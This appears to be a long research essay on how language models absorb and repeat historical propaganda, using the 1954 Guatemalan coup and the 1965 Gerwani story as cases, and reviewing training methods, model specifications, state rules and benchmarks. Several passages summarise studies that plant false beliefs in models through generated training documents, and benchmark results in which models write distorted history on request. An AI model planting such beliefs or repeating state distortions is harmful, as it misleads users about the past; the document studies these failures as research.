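In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, more than a third of them parliamentary or legal records. The model had no information about later inventions and made up explanations for them from what it had learned, describing a computer, for instance, as a "hypertrophied lung". It also kept the period's attitudes to empire and gender. In its internal representation of words, "progress" lies close to "dominion", and its training text had five masculine pronouns for every feminine one.

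Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately kept these prejudices, arguing that removing them would falsify the record. That is a sensible choice for a research tool whose users know what it was trained on. The same prejudices would be a serious fault in a chatbot that people consult for facts. In both cases, the model has no way to detect that Victorian writers were wrong.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. To check that it really stops at 1913, they gave it descriptions of historical events with their dates and measured its surprise in bits per byte:

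BPB = −log₂ P(description) / (length in bytes)

A description's score rises as P, the probability the model gives it, falls. Scores from TypewriterLM and other history models rose for events after the models' cut-off dates, while those from Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly level.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a history model. Old books carry modern library stamps and catalog notes. Luo and colleagues report that talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters whose knowledge was meant to stop at the end of 1930, can name the US president of 1936. Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because modern models often write the sample answers, which then reflect a modern outlook. TypewriterLM's developers therefore accepted a sample answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1914.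 Later knowledge may include corrections to old stories, so a model that rejects such a story has not necessarily worked out that it is false.

None of this shows directly how these models handle propaganda. Luo and colleagues tested models' knowledge of events, not their repetition of false stories, and books make up over 97 percent of TypewriterLM's text. A better experiment would compare models whose training text ends before a propaganda campaign with models whose text ends after it. Luo and colleagues mention one family, Ranke-4B, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, which would suit the atrocity stories of the First World War. They also mention a group of much smaller models with cut-offs between 1900 and 1963, trained on newspapers from American Stories. The training text for one with a cut-off soon after 1954 would include some coverage of the Guatemalan coup but none of the CIA's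 files. These smaller models fill in missing words rather than hold conversations, but a researcher could still have one complete "The revolt in Guatemala was led by". Because the models are weak, the researcher would need to compare any error with the errors they make on subjects without propaganda.

### Removing duplicates

Every reprint adds to the loss, so an obvious remedy is to keep only one copy of each text. In the rebel army example, this would leave one dispatch and one historian's account, and p would fall from 92 to 50 percent. The model would still not favor the truth, but it would no longer favor the wire story just because more editors had printed it.

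Ordinary deduplication misses many copies of the state's text. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX, which had already been deduplicated. Ordinary methods mostly catch pages that are identical or nearly so, but the state's text often appeared within pages that otherwise differed. A program like the one behind Newswire would do better on old newspapers because it also recognizes shortened versions.

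Removing duplicates can do harm if an editor cut the attribution from the copy that is kept, so the developer should keep the version with the fullest attribution, not the first one the program finds. The number of reprints is also useful to historians, and a developer can record it in a separate field without training the model on every copy.

### Names and dates attached during training

A model could also learn which sources to trust. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. The training data also contained unsourced examples of the chatbots' behavior. When these examples agreed with TechNews more often, the model learned to answer as TechNews did, even if TechNews was right only 75 percent of the time. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable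 sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) argues for a similar effect.

Slocum and colleagues found no such effect. They rewrote their false documents to feature real, respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model accepted the false claims equally well each time. The results may be compatible, because the training data in the earlier experiment showed which source was usually right, while Slocum's documents all agreed and so gave the model no way to learn which sources were more reliable. If this is the explanation, adding "United Press, 19 June 1954" to a dispatch will help only when the collection also contains enough corrections to show what such dispatches got wrong.

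United Press was right about most things, so a model that learned its average reliability would trust it too much on Guatemala. The date may be more useful than the publisher's name, because it lets the model connect the figure of 5,000 with June 1954 and the figure of 480 with later research.

Another of Slocum's experiments suggests what a label might do. The researchers put a meaningless tag before each false document and trained the model on the document but not on the tag. The model then brought up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, but affirmed it about as firmly when asked. A label with a source and date carries more information than this tag, but a model that rarely brings up a labeled story unprompted may still treat it as true.

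It is also hard to predict a model's preferred sources from the contents of a text collection. Khan and colleagues, in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), counted how often news outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' preferences among those outlets. But one phrase is a crude measure, and the researchers had to use open collections instead of the models' real training data.

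### Warnings that a document is false

A developer could go further and put a warning such as "Historians have shown that this report is false" above a debunked story. This might not work well, because the model is still trained to predict every word of the story and so learns it anyway. The warning helps only if the model also learns to connect the two and recalls both when somebody asks about the story.

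Experiments with warnings given after training, or in the question itself, are discouraging. Slocum and colleagues told their model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its belief in the false claims only slightly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that in 37 to 71 percent of cases, models repeated their answer after a question was negated. For example, a model might answer Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They traced this to models processing negation by suppressing the original answer, sometimes too weakly.

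*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests the distinction between undercutting and rebutting evidence almost directly. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, along with another source's answer and a statement of how often that source was right. With four options and wrong guesses spread evenly, an answer from a source that is right with probability r has this likelihood ratio:

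r / [(1 − r) / 3]

When the source is described as 25 percent reliable, the ratio is 1, so its answer should make no difference. The model should rule the answer out at 0 percent, where the ratio is 0. Both models shifted substantially toward the source's answer in each case. They also shifted more for a source described as 1 percent reliable than for one described as 5 percent reliable, so they were not simply giving the warning too little weight.

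These experiments concern questions and instructions, and a warning repeated across thousands of training documents might work better. Even so, stating the correct account next to the false one seems safer than relying on the word "false". A note under the Anaheim dispatch could say that Castillo Armas led about 480 men and that the CIA organized the invasion. The model would then learn to predict the right figure as well as the wrong one.

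Slocum's results also suggest how to write such corrections. Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, while realism mattered much less. Generating 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $16 to $80, depending on the model that wrote them. At that price, a developer could afford to reinforce corrections for the best-known planted stories, but a government could just as easily pay for documents that reinforce its own version.

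### When retrieved documents disagree

Retrieval can keep a document's name and date attached, but it can only give the model what the search finds. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that chatbots often cite state media because these sites are free to read, while many prominent Western outlets charge readers and block AI companies. Copyright similarly affects which old newspapers are free to read. *The engine behind the answer*, Gazzetta's audit of how models answer questions about Iran in Persian, found that models gave nearly the same kind of answer when they received identical search results. This suggests that the search can matter more than the choice of model, though a single language model scored all the answers and no second human scorer checked its scores.

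In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined what models do when retrieved documents conflict. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The tables described invented people, buildings and events, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each answer when no source was named, and then how that changed when they attributed each table to an invented source.

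The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although the tables gave no way to tell which answer was right.

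Trusting the government first is reasonable for a date of birth, but risky when the government is a party to the dispute. A model that did this would favor the State Department's 1983 volume, which left out the CIA, over a journalist who described the agency's role. It would also favor the department's 2003 volume, which is right. Both volumes have the same publisher, so a model can't use the publisher's rank to choose between them. It has to consider what each publisher had to hide and when it was writing.

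Repetition overturned this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's table twice, all the models preferred it to the government's, an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users produced a shift of about 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A search that returns ten reprints of a wire story and one historian's correction would expose a model to the same error.

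An instruction to consider the sources and ignore simple repetition helped but was usually not enough. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent while preserving at least 72.5 percent of the model's original preference between sources. For archives, it would also help to group reprints beforehand and show the model each dispatch once, with a list of the papers that printed it.

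The models in these tests had to make a single choice without step-by-step reasoning, and they were much weaker than today's best. A model that reasons before it answers may notice that ten reports share the same wording, but it would still need to judge how far to trust their common source on the particular point. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment in the answer. The paper also reports that a single rating for each source is a poor guide, because credibility depends on the claim. The *New York Times* of June 1954 might deserve a high rating for its stock prices and a lower one for its reports from Guatemala, where it had agreed not to send Gruson.

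## What a model should say when the old record is wrong

Even when a model judges a source correctly, its developer must decide how it should answer. The model could state the current scholarly account, report each source with its provenance, present competing accounts side by side, or follow the official account where the user lives. The developer could also remove or down-weight tainted sources before training. These five approaches give different answers to the question "Did Gerwani women mutilate the generals?", although the autopsies leave little doubt about the facts.

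### Stating the current scholarly account

A model that follows historians would answer:

> No. The doctors who examined the bodies found gunshot wounds and blunt injuries, but nobody had cut off genitals or gouged out eyes. The Indonesian army spread the story in October 1965, and historians now reject it.

This answer is correct, and the user learns that from the first word. Most people who ask this want to know what happened, and historians have compared records that the user will never see. The rule also works when a false account is repeated often, because a thousand reprints of the army's story do not change what historians conclude from the autopsies.

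A model that followed the rule in 1986, a year before the autopsy reports came out, could not have given this answer. The rule also doesn't cover claims that no historian has examined, which probably include most of the minor claims in old newspapers.

Citing historians may not persuade people who learned the story from a schoolbook, since a historian wrote the schoolbook too. When Wieringa told Indonesian women's activists in 1998 that the story was false, some of them asked for proof. The answer above gives some proof by mentioning the doctors, but an answer that said only "historians reject this" would also satisfy the rule.

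### Reporting each source with its provenance

A model could instead describe the sources:

The army newspaper *Berita Yudha* reported on 11 October 1965 that the killers had gouged out eyes and cut off genitals. The army controlled nearly all Indonesian news at the time. Doctors who had examined the bodies reported to General Suharto that they had found no such mutilation. Women the army had arrested later said that soldiers had tortured them until they agreed to anything.

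Every sentence here would stay true if historians changed their minds, and the user can see the evidence. The rule also works for claims historians have ignored. A model can report that the figure of 5,000 men came from an exiled Guatemalan leader through United Press, even without a reliable count of the men.

But the answer leaves out the conclusion that the story is false. A historian would draw it at once, while a hurried reader might gather only that the sources conflict. The user has to do the hardest part, drawing that conclusion, usually with less information than the model has. The choice of sources can also mislead. A list of four army newspapers followed by one autopsy report could be accurate in every line and still make the story look well supported.

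The model also needs access to the provenance. If the rule requires a source and the model answers from memory, it may invent a plausible newspaper and date. That would be worse than giving no source, because the user would then trust the claim for a false reason. The rule is therefore better suited to models that can retrieve the documents.

### Presenting the accounts side by side

A model that avoids taking sides might answer:

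> According to the Indonesian army, Gerwani women tortured and castrated the generals. Critics of the army say that the autopsies found no mutilation and that the story was propaganda.

Companies have good reasons to like this rule. Their chatbots serve people on both sides of many political disputes, and a company that decided all of them for its users would have a lot of power over public opinion. Also, if the model is wrong about which account is better, the user has at least heard of the other one.

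On this question, though, the answer is misleading. It presents the findings of doctors who reported to Suharto himself as an opinion held by his critics, and a user with no prior view could reasonably conclude that the two accounts are equally likely to be true. A government can create a second account of any event by printing one, and this rule would keep that account in circulation for as long as anybody repeated it.

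One fix is to give each account space in proportion to its support, with evidence counting before acceptance. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, asks for attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support" (OpenAI, 2025). On most scientific questions, the accepted view is also the one with the best evidence. But in Indonesia, where the government taught the army's story for decades, that story is widely accepted even though the evidence is against it. A model that measured support by acceptance would give most of its answer to the falsehood.

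### Following the official account where the user lives

A model that followed the version in Suharto's schoolbooks would tell a user in Jakarta:

> Yes. Communist women tortured and mutilated the generals at Lubang Buaya.

This is false, and it repeats a slander that helped get women killed. A user in Nairobi who asked the same question might get no answer, because few governments outside Indonesia have an official account of the event.

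Supporters of the rule can argue that a foreign company should not overrule what a nation teaches its children, and that the company's local staff may go to prison if its model contradicts it. The official account is also sometimes right. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, so a model that followed the official account there would answer questions about the Holocaust accurately.

However, the facts about the generals' injuries are the same wherever the user lives. The rule also helps governments most on the subjects where they have most to hide. It usually goes further than the law requires. Indonesia's new criminal code, in force since January 2026, punishes spreading communism but exempts scholarly study, and it does not require anyone to say that Gerwani castrated the generals.

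A pupil studying for an exam may still need to know the official account. The model can give it and label it as official, for example by explaining that Indonesian schoolbooks long blamed communist women and that the autopsies contradict the schoolbooks.

### Removing tainted sources before training

If a developer removes only the army's newspapers, the model will probably still answer no, because it can learn about the story from the historians who refuted it. But a filter that removes every text containing the story will remove those historians' work too, since they quote it. The model might then answer:

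> I have no information about whether this happened.

Filters that search for a planted text's wording can also flag works that expose the planting. The State Department's 2003 volume prints all of "Kremlin Coordination of Guatemalan Moves", so a search for that article's phrases would flag the book that exposed it.

The attraction of filtering is that a model can't repeat a story it never learned, and nobody has to rely on its judgment when a user asks. Down-weighting is a milder version in which the developer keeps the text but reduces its effect on training. Take the earlier example of twelve reprints with the figure of 5,000 men and one historian with the figure of 480, and multiply the loss on each reprint by a weight w between 0 and 1:

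L(p) = −12w ln p − ln(1 − p)

The loss is now lowest at p = 12w / (12w + 1), where p is again the probability the model gives to 5,000. With w = 1 this is 92 percent, as before. With w = 1/12 it is 50 percent, and with w = 1/100 it is about 11 percent. But if the collection contains no correction, the second term disappears, and the loss is lowest at p = 1 for any weight above zero. In this simplified calculation, down-weighting therefore has no effect on claims that historians have not corrected, where help is most needed.

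The developer also has to decide which sources are tainted by propaganda. A filter on Nazi sources in 1943 would have removed the true accusation about Katyn, while the Soviet commission's false report would probably have passed because it was the official inquiry of an Allied government. A list of newspapers under army control in 1965 would include *Berita Yudha* but not the foreign papers that printed what British officials had given them.

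Historians want propaganda to remain available because it is evidence of what people were told. The *Berita Yudha* article is good evidence of what its readers could have believed that October, though not of the generals' injuries. Many of the killers later said they acted because of the army's reports of hidden weapons and mass graves, and nobody can assess that explanation without the reports. Gilby could show that a British newsletter had copied an Indonesian army dossier because both texts survived.

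When a developer drops a newspaper from a training collection, the direct loss falls on the model's users, since historians can still find the newspaper in the library. Someone who finds a 1965 clipping among a grandparent's papers and asks whether it is true needs a model that recognizes the story.

### Choosing a rule by the state of the evidence

The Gerwani question is settled, so the answer should open with the verdict and then give enough of the sources to support it:

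> No. Doctors examined the bodies for General Suharto and found no such mutilation. Newspapers under army control printed the story in October 1965, and Indonesian schools later taught the army's version, which is partly why many people still believe it.

The second half of this answer matters to a user who grew up with the story because it explains how so many people came to believe something false, without suggesting they were foolish.

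Where historians who have seen the evidence disagree, the side-by-side format is accurate. A user might ask whether the Communist Party planned the kidnappings, and the model could answer:

> Many historians now think that the party's leader, D. N. Aidit, was deeply involved in the plot and hid it from most of the party's leadership. Others trace it mainly to a rift within the army. The evidence does not support the army's claim that the whole party was responsible.

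The two sides here are scholarly accounts that deal with the same evidence. The army's version is present but does not get equal standing, and the user can tell from the word "many" which account has more support.

If no historian has examined a claim, the model should say where the claim came from and that it can't tell whether the claim is true. If the only available information is that a government planted the story, the model should call it unsupported, not false.

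### Reporting a claim and asserting it

The sentence "*Berita Yudha* reported that the killers had gouged out the generals' eyes" is true, but without the attribution it becomes false, because it then asserts the claim instead of reporting it. A reader would check the first version against the newspaper and the second against the autopsies.

The choice of verb can turn a reported claim into an endorsed one. A summary that begins "The article reveals that" or "The article notes that" presents what follows as true. "Alleges" implies doubt, which is fair to the mutilation story but would be odd for a funeral notice in the same newspaper. "Reports" and "says" are close to neutral. Attribution also belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because people copy single sentences, just as editors in 1954 cut dispatches.

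A model can report a claim accurately and still mislead the user if it has information showing that the claim is false and the user does not. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI treated this as "lying by omission", which it defined as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". How much a model should add depends on the user's request.

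A summary of the *Berita Yudha* article should include the mutilation claim, since that was the point of the article. Leaving it out because it is false would misrepresent what the newspaper printed. The model can add one sentence after the summary noting that the autopsies contradict the claim. A historian cataloguing three thousand articles needs that warning once, because a note in every record would mix the model's comments with the evidence.

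A model has less room to correct the record in a **translation**. If the army wrote "Gerwani witches", the translation has to keep "witches". "Gestapu" should not become "the September 30th Movement", because the army's choice of name was part of its message. Likewise, Sukarno's neutral "Gestok" should not become a loaded term such as "Gestapu". A translator who corrects errors in propaganda makes its author look more honest than he was, so any correction should go in a note outside the text.

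For a school lesson, the model can turn the story into an exercise in judging sources. Pupils could read a short extract from the army's newspaper beside a description of the autopsy findings, then discuss what each writer knew and wanted. The lesson should still tell them which source is right, because pupils who only compare the two may remember the more vivid one. If an Indonesian teacher has to teach the official account, the model can prepare the material, label it as the curriculum's version, and tell the teacher plainly that the evidence contradicts it.

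Users also ask questions that assume the story is true, such as "Why did the Gerwani women mutilate the generals?" If a model answers with motives, it implies that the mutilation happened. It should first correct the premise, and can then explain why the army made the claim. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the company updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

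When a model writes fiction or advocacy, it asserts nothing on its own behalf. A screenwriter may need an army radio bulletin from October 1965, and a believable one would contain the lie. The October 2025 Model Spec allowed similar requests, including made-up government statistics for a satirical article. It also allowed an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and OpenAI's sample answer mentioned the millions of deaths. A convincing bulletin could fool people if somebody posted it without the film, so a label at the top is sensible, though whoever posts it can remove the label.

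### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Planted wire stories are probably such a situation, because no company can write a rule for each one.

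Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the Model Spec's stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. By this standard, a person who writes in Indonesian has not asked for the army's version. A model that describes a government more favorably in that government's own language, as Waight and colleagues found, probably falls short of the standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

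In its guidance on controversial history, the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec asked for evidence-based answers to factual questions, drawn from reliable sources. It told models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. A model following this guidance would state the scholarly account on settled questions, which rules out the side-by-side answer about Gerwani. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are still a reasonable guide to what the company intends.

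One example in that edition was a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI's approved answer described the protests and massacre of 1989 and added that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejected a refusal and an answer that described the square's parades and monuments but left out 1989. Everything in the latter answer could be true, but it failed by omission, as did the State Department's 1983 volume on Guatemala.

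OpenAI also limits how far its own products may adapt to a country. Under the 2025 text, localization could override only "guidelines", the weakest class of instruction, unless the law required more. Mowshowitz reports that the high-level principles containing this limit are unchanged. The 2025 text ranked objectivity above a guideline, so ChatGPT should not have adopted the army's account just because a user was in Jakarta. But the instruction not to avoid sensitive topics was only a guideline, so localization could suppress an answer more easily than slant one. The legal exception is a larger gap, because it would let OpenAI comply if a country made its official history compulsory, though the company promised to be open about significant changes of this kind.

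Businesses and agencies that build their own products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In another of the 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. An education ministry could similarly try to have a school app present its version of the events of 1965. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but it is unclear whether they would stop a ministry that believed its textbook was accurate.

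Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Gerwani question is easy once the model has the autopsies. Aidit's role is a better test, and so is an unchecked claim in a 1954 dispatch.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to match their confidence to the evidence, even when this puts them at odds with official scientific or government bodies. This directly contradicts the rule that a model should follow the local official account. It also leaves the model free to question a scholarly consensus, which would have helped a well-informed model in 1984 but could encourage an overconfident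 one to reject good history.

The constitution's honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay requested by a user does not count as a lie. Anthropic also wants balanced answers to contested questions but warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. A model that followed this advice would answer the Gerwani question with a plain no and explain that the Aidit question is disputed.

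### American procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. One principle requires models to be truthful, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. One complaint in the order was that a model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

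The order's wording fits the best answers to both questions about 1965: the plain no about Gerwani and the admission of doubt about Aidit. But the order does not define historical accuracy, so much depends on who judges it. An official who checked a model's answers on Guatemala against the State Department's volume in 1984 would have found nothing in it to support a true statement about the CIA. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring its reviewers to consult independent scholarship when the government took part in the events.

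Another order, which Trump issued in March 2025, told the Interior Department to ensure that its monuments and markers do not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living". The order does not apply to language models, but if reviewers held chatbots to its standard, an accurate account of the 1954 coup might fail because of how it portrays American officials.

### Chinese rules on history

China comes closest to requiring models to give the official account. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of generated content. The measures do not specify what a provider should do when an accurate answer contradicts the Communist Party's account of its own past.

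Other Chinese laws make the safer choice fairly obvious. A 2018 law forbids distorting or defaming the deeds of heroes and martyrs, and since 2021 the criminal code has allowed up to three years in prison for insulting or slandering them. That year a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months after he questioned the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India.

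In 2024, Chinese regulators issued a technical document on how providers should test their models, and that document is the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025. Providers need one set of questions that the model must refuse and another that it must not refuse. The second set covers subjects including China's history and its heroes and martyrs, and the model may refuse at most 5 percent of it. A provider therefore can't just train its model to avoid history and has to teach it acceptable answers.

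The same document requires providers to assess each source of training text and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". This is the rule of removing tainted sources, but a government decides what counts as tainted. The test is whether the content breaks Chinese rules, so an archive of accurate foreign reports from June 1989 could fail while a false official account of the same events passed. Providers have no obvious reason under these rules to defend the Indonesian army's story, so a Chinese model might answer the Gerwani question correctly and still follow the official account of China's own past.

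## Testing models on revised history

Because a company's published rules do not show how its models answer, researchers put the same questions to several models and grade the answers against an account that historians accept. No existing test covers the whole problem of old propaganda, and a model would score well on the closest one by rejecting every government's version of events.

### The HistoricalMisinfo benchmark

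The closest test is HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) pairs two short accounts of each event, one that follows mainstream scholarship and one distorted account that a government or political movement has promoted. The paper calls the second account "revisionist", in roughly Tucker's narrow sense. In 1957, for example, a nuclear waste tank exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The factual account describes radiation spreading across the Urals and the evacuation of villages. In the distorted account, Soviet officials say nothing or speak of a small industrial accident.

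The researchers turned each event into eleven kinds of request, because people ask about history in many ways. These included plain questions and requests for a textbook chapter, a fact check, a museum label, a commemorative speech, a social media post or a two-sided debate. The language model Gemma 3 wrote all 5,500 requests. It also wrote a second set worded to push a model toward the distorted account, such as a request to defend a country against "false accusations".

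Five models answered both sets. Three other models, again including Gemma 3, judged the answers. Each judge saw both accounts and decided whether an answer was closer to the factual one. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of judges marked as non-factual.

| Model | Neutral request | Request for the distorted account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
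| Qwen3 32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

The judges also sorted the non-factual answers by type. Under neutral requests, answers that stated the distortion as fact received only 1.6 to 16.2 percent of the ratings, depending on the model, while softening and false balance together made up 60 to 85 percent. A softened answer might describe a famine that a state had caused as "agricultural difficulties". The models failed most often when writing social media posts, museum labels and debates, and did better with fact checks, policy briefs and textbook chapters. A 280-character post has little room for detail, and the models often omitted the worst part of the event.

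### What the HistoricalMisinfo scores measure

The jump to over 80 percent mostly measures whether models do as users ask. GPT-4.1 mini gave a factual answer to about 88 percent of the neutral requests, so it had usually learned the factual account of the events it then misdescribed on request. The pro-Stalin essay that OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allowed would probably count as a failure in this test. Compliance can still do harm, because someone who reads a false museum label never sees the request that produced it. It would be more useful to report the results for labels, textbook chapters and fact checks separately from those for debates and speeches.

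The neutral scores have problems too. In the researchers' example, the request for the Kyshtym label mentioned only "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The model responded with an invented dam breach, which is a bad answer but has nothing to do with Soviet propaganda. Other requests may have been too easy, because Gemma 3 had the factual account when writing them and could have included part of the answer.

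The judges' instructions are more worrying, because they said to fail an answer that minimized an atrocity but not one that gave too high a death toll. A model could therefore repeat the inflated German count of the bodies at Katyn and still pass. The benchmark also can't detect a model that rejects true claims because a government made them, since the promoted account of every event in the set is a distortion.

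No professional historian helped build the dataset or grade the answers, although five graduate students in language processing rated a subset. This hardly matters for the Holocaust, where evidence is abundant and easy to find, but it matters more for Guinea, which has 50 events in the dataset and a failure rate of 38.4 percent. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do worse where there is little documentation in English. But scarce documentation also makes it harder for non-specialists to write a correct factual account, so some of the failures recorded for Guinea may be errors in the answer key.

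China, Russia, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines supply 84.2 percent of the events. Guatemala has two and Indonesia one, and the researchers do not say whether these are the 1954 coup and the massacres of 1965. The judges failed four of the 110 answers on Guatemala (3.6 percent) and three of the 55 on Indonesia (5.5 percent). Those are good results, but they rest on three events and do not cover questions in Spanish or Indonesian. The five models are also medium-sized and no longer current, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how today's best models would perform.

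### Tests of historical knowledge

Models have learned a lot of history. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that in 2024, seven models scored between 33.6 and 46 percent on HiST-LLM, a multiple-choice test drawn from a databank of past societies. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam in history. The two best scored about 96 percent, while human candidates averaged 44.1 percent.

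One type of error in the Polish exam bears directly on old newspapers. When asked about the order of several documents, six of the eight models relied on the events described in them rather than on when and why their authors wrote them. Trzoss and colleagues call this "source decontextualization". A model that read the Anaheim dispatch this way would treat it as evidence of an army's size, though it is better evidence of what an exile leader told United Press.

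Some of the exam's essay topics required an argument against the stated thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to provide one in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the rest. High marks for an essay on a disputed event are therefore weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about China's imperial examinations. The models did well on historical reasoning, but on terms and precise facts they fell far behind historians who had access to reference works. Minor claims in old newspapers mostly concern such facts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the opposite skill, writing as people would have written between 1831 and 1930, and found no model fully persuasive. A model needs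 some of that skill to write a believable army broadcast for a film, but it should not answer a factual question as someone from that period would.

An older audit suggests that chatbots are less accurate about lesser-known events. For *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) collected 666 answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine from three chatbots in September 2023. At best, about half the answers matched what experts had established. The chatbots usually got the Babyn Yar massacre right but did worse on less famous killings, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. All three chatbots have changed a lot since then, so the overall accuracy figure is out of date.

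### The same question in other languages

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer, as Waight and colleagues did, but used 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something. Eleven models, questioned in twelve languages, gave 75,896 answers. A model's odds of naming a claimant were about 80 percent higher when the question was in the language of that person's country, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 64 percent. Alexander Popov, Russia's candidate for the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 percent of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages.

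Popov has a real claim to the invention, so naming him in Russian is not an error. Only 4.6 percent of the answers named a single inventor without mentioning rivals. The study therefore shows that language affects which facts appear in a model's answers, but not that it makes those answers false.

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports larger gaps on national disputes. Hungarian answers about the population of Transylvania scored only 0.38 for agreement with the consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the consensus was the most common answer across models and languages, not the view of historians, so if most models had learned the same national myth, a model that contradicted it would have scored badly.

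### Tests of how models use sources

Real events are poorly suited to testing how a model weighs sources, because the model may already have learned the answer. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) avoided this in *LaunderBench* by inventing everything. In one case, several web pages give 1204 as the founding year of Veramoor, a fictional place, but all of them depend on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The benchmark has 100 such cases, 96 of which have a matching version where at least two independent records support the claim.

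Seven of the twelve models presented the badly sourced claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of cases. The other five did so in at most 5 percent of cases and still accepted 79 to 100 percent of the well-sourced claims. Jiao and colleagues calculate a discrimination score by subtracting the share of badly sourced claims a model accepts from the share of well-sourced claims it accepts. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.95 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. A model that accepted every claim or rejected every claim would score 0.

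In a second experiment, the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims that went back to one source and 93 of 100 that went back to two. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been nearly perfect in the first experiment, accepted 68 and 75, respectively. It had apparently been reacting to the forum writer's admission of guesswork. The second experiment is closer to the problem in archives, because a planted story contains no admission that it was planted.

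A model can judge a source correctly but leave that judgment out when it summarizes the source. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it recognized 97 of the 100 badly sourced claims. But its written summary omitted the doubts about them, and when it answered from that summary instead of the original pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established.

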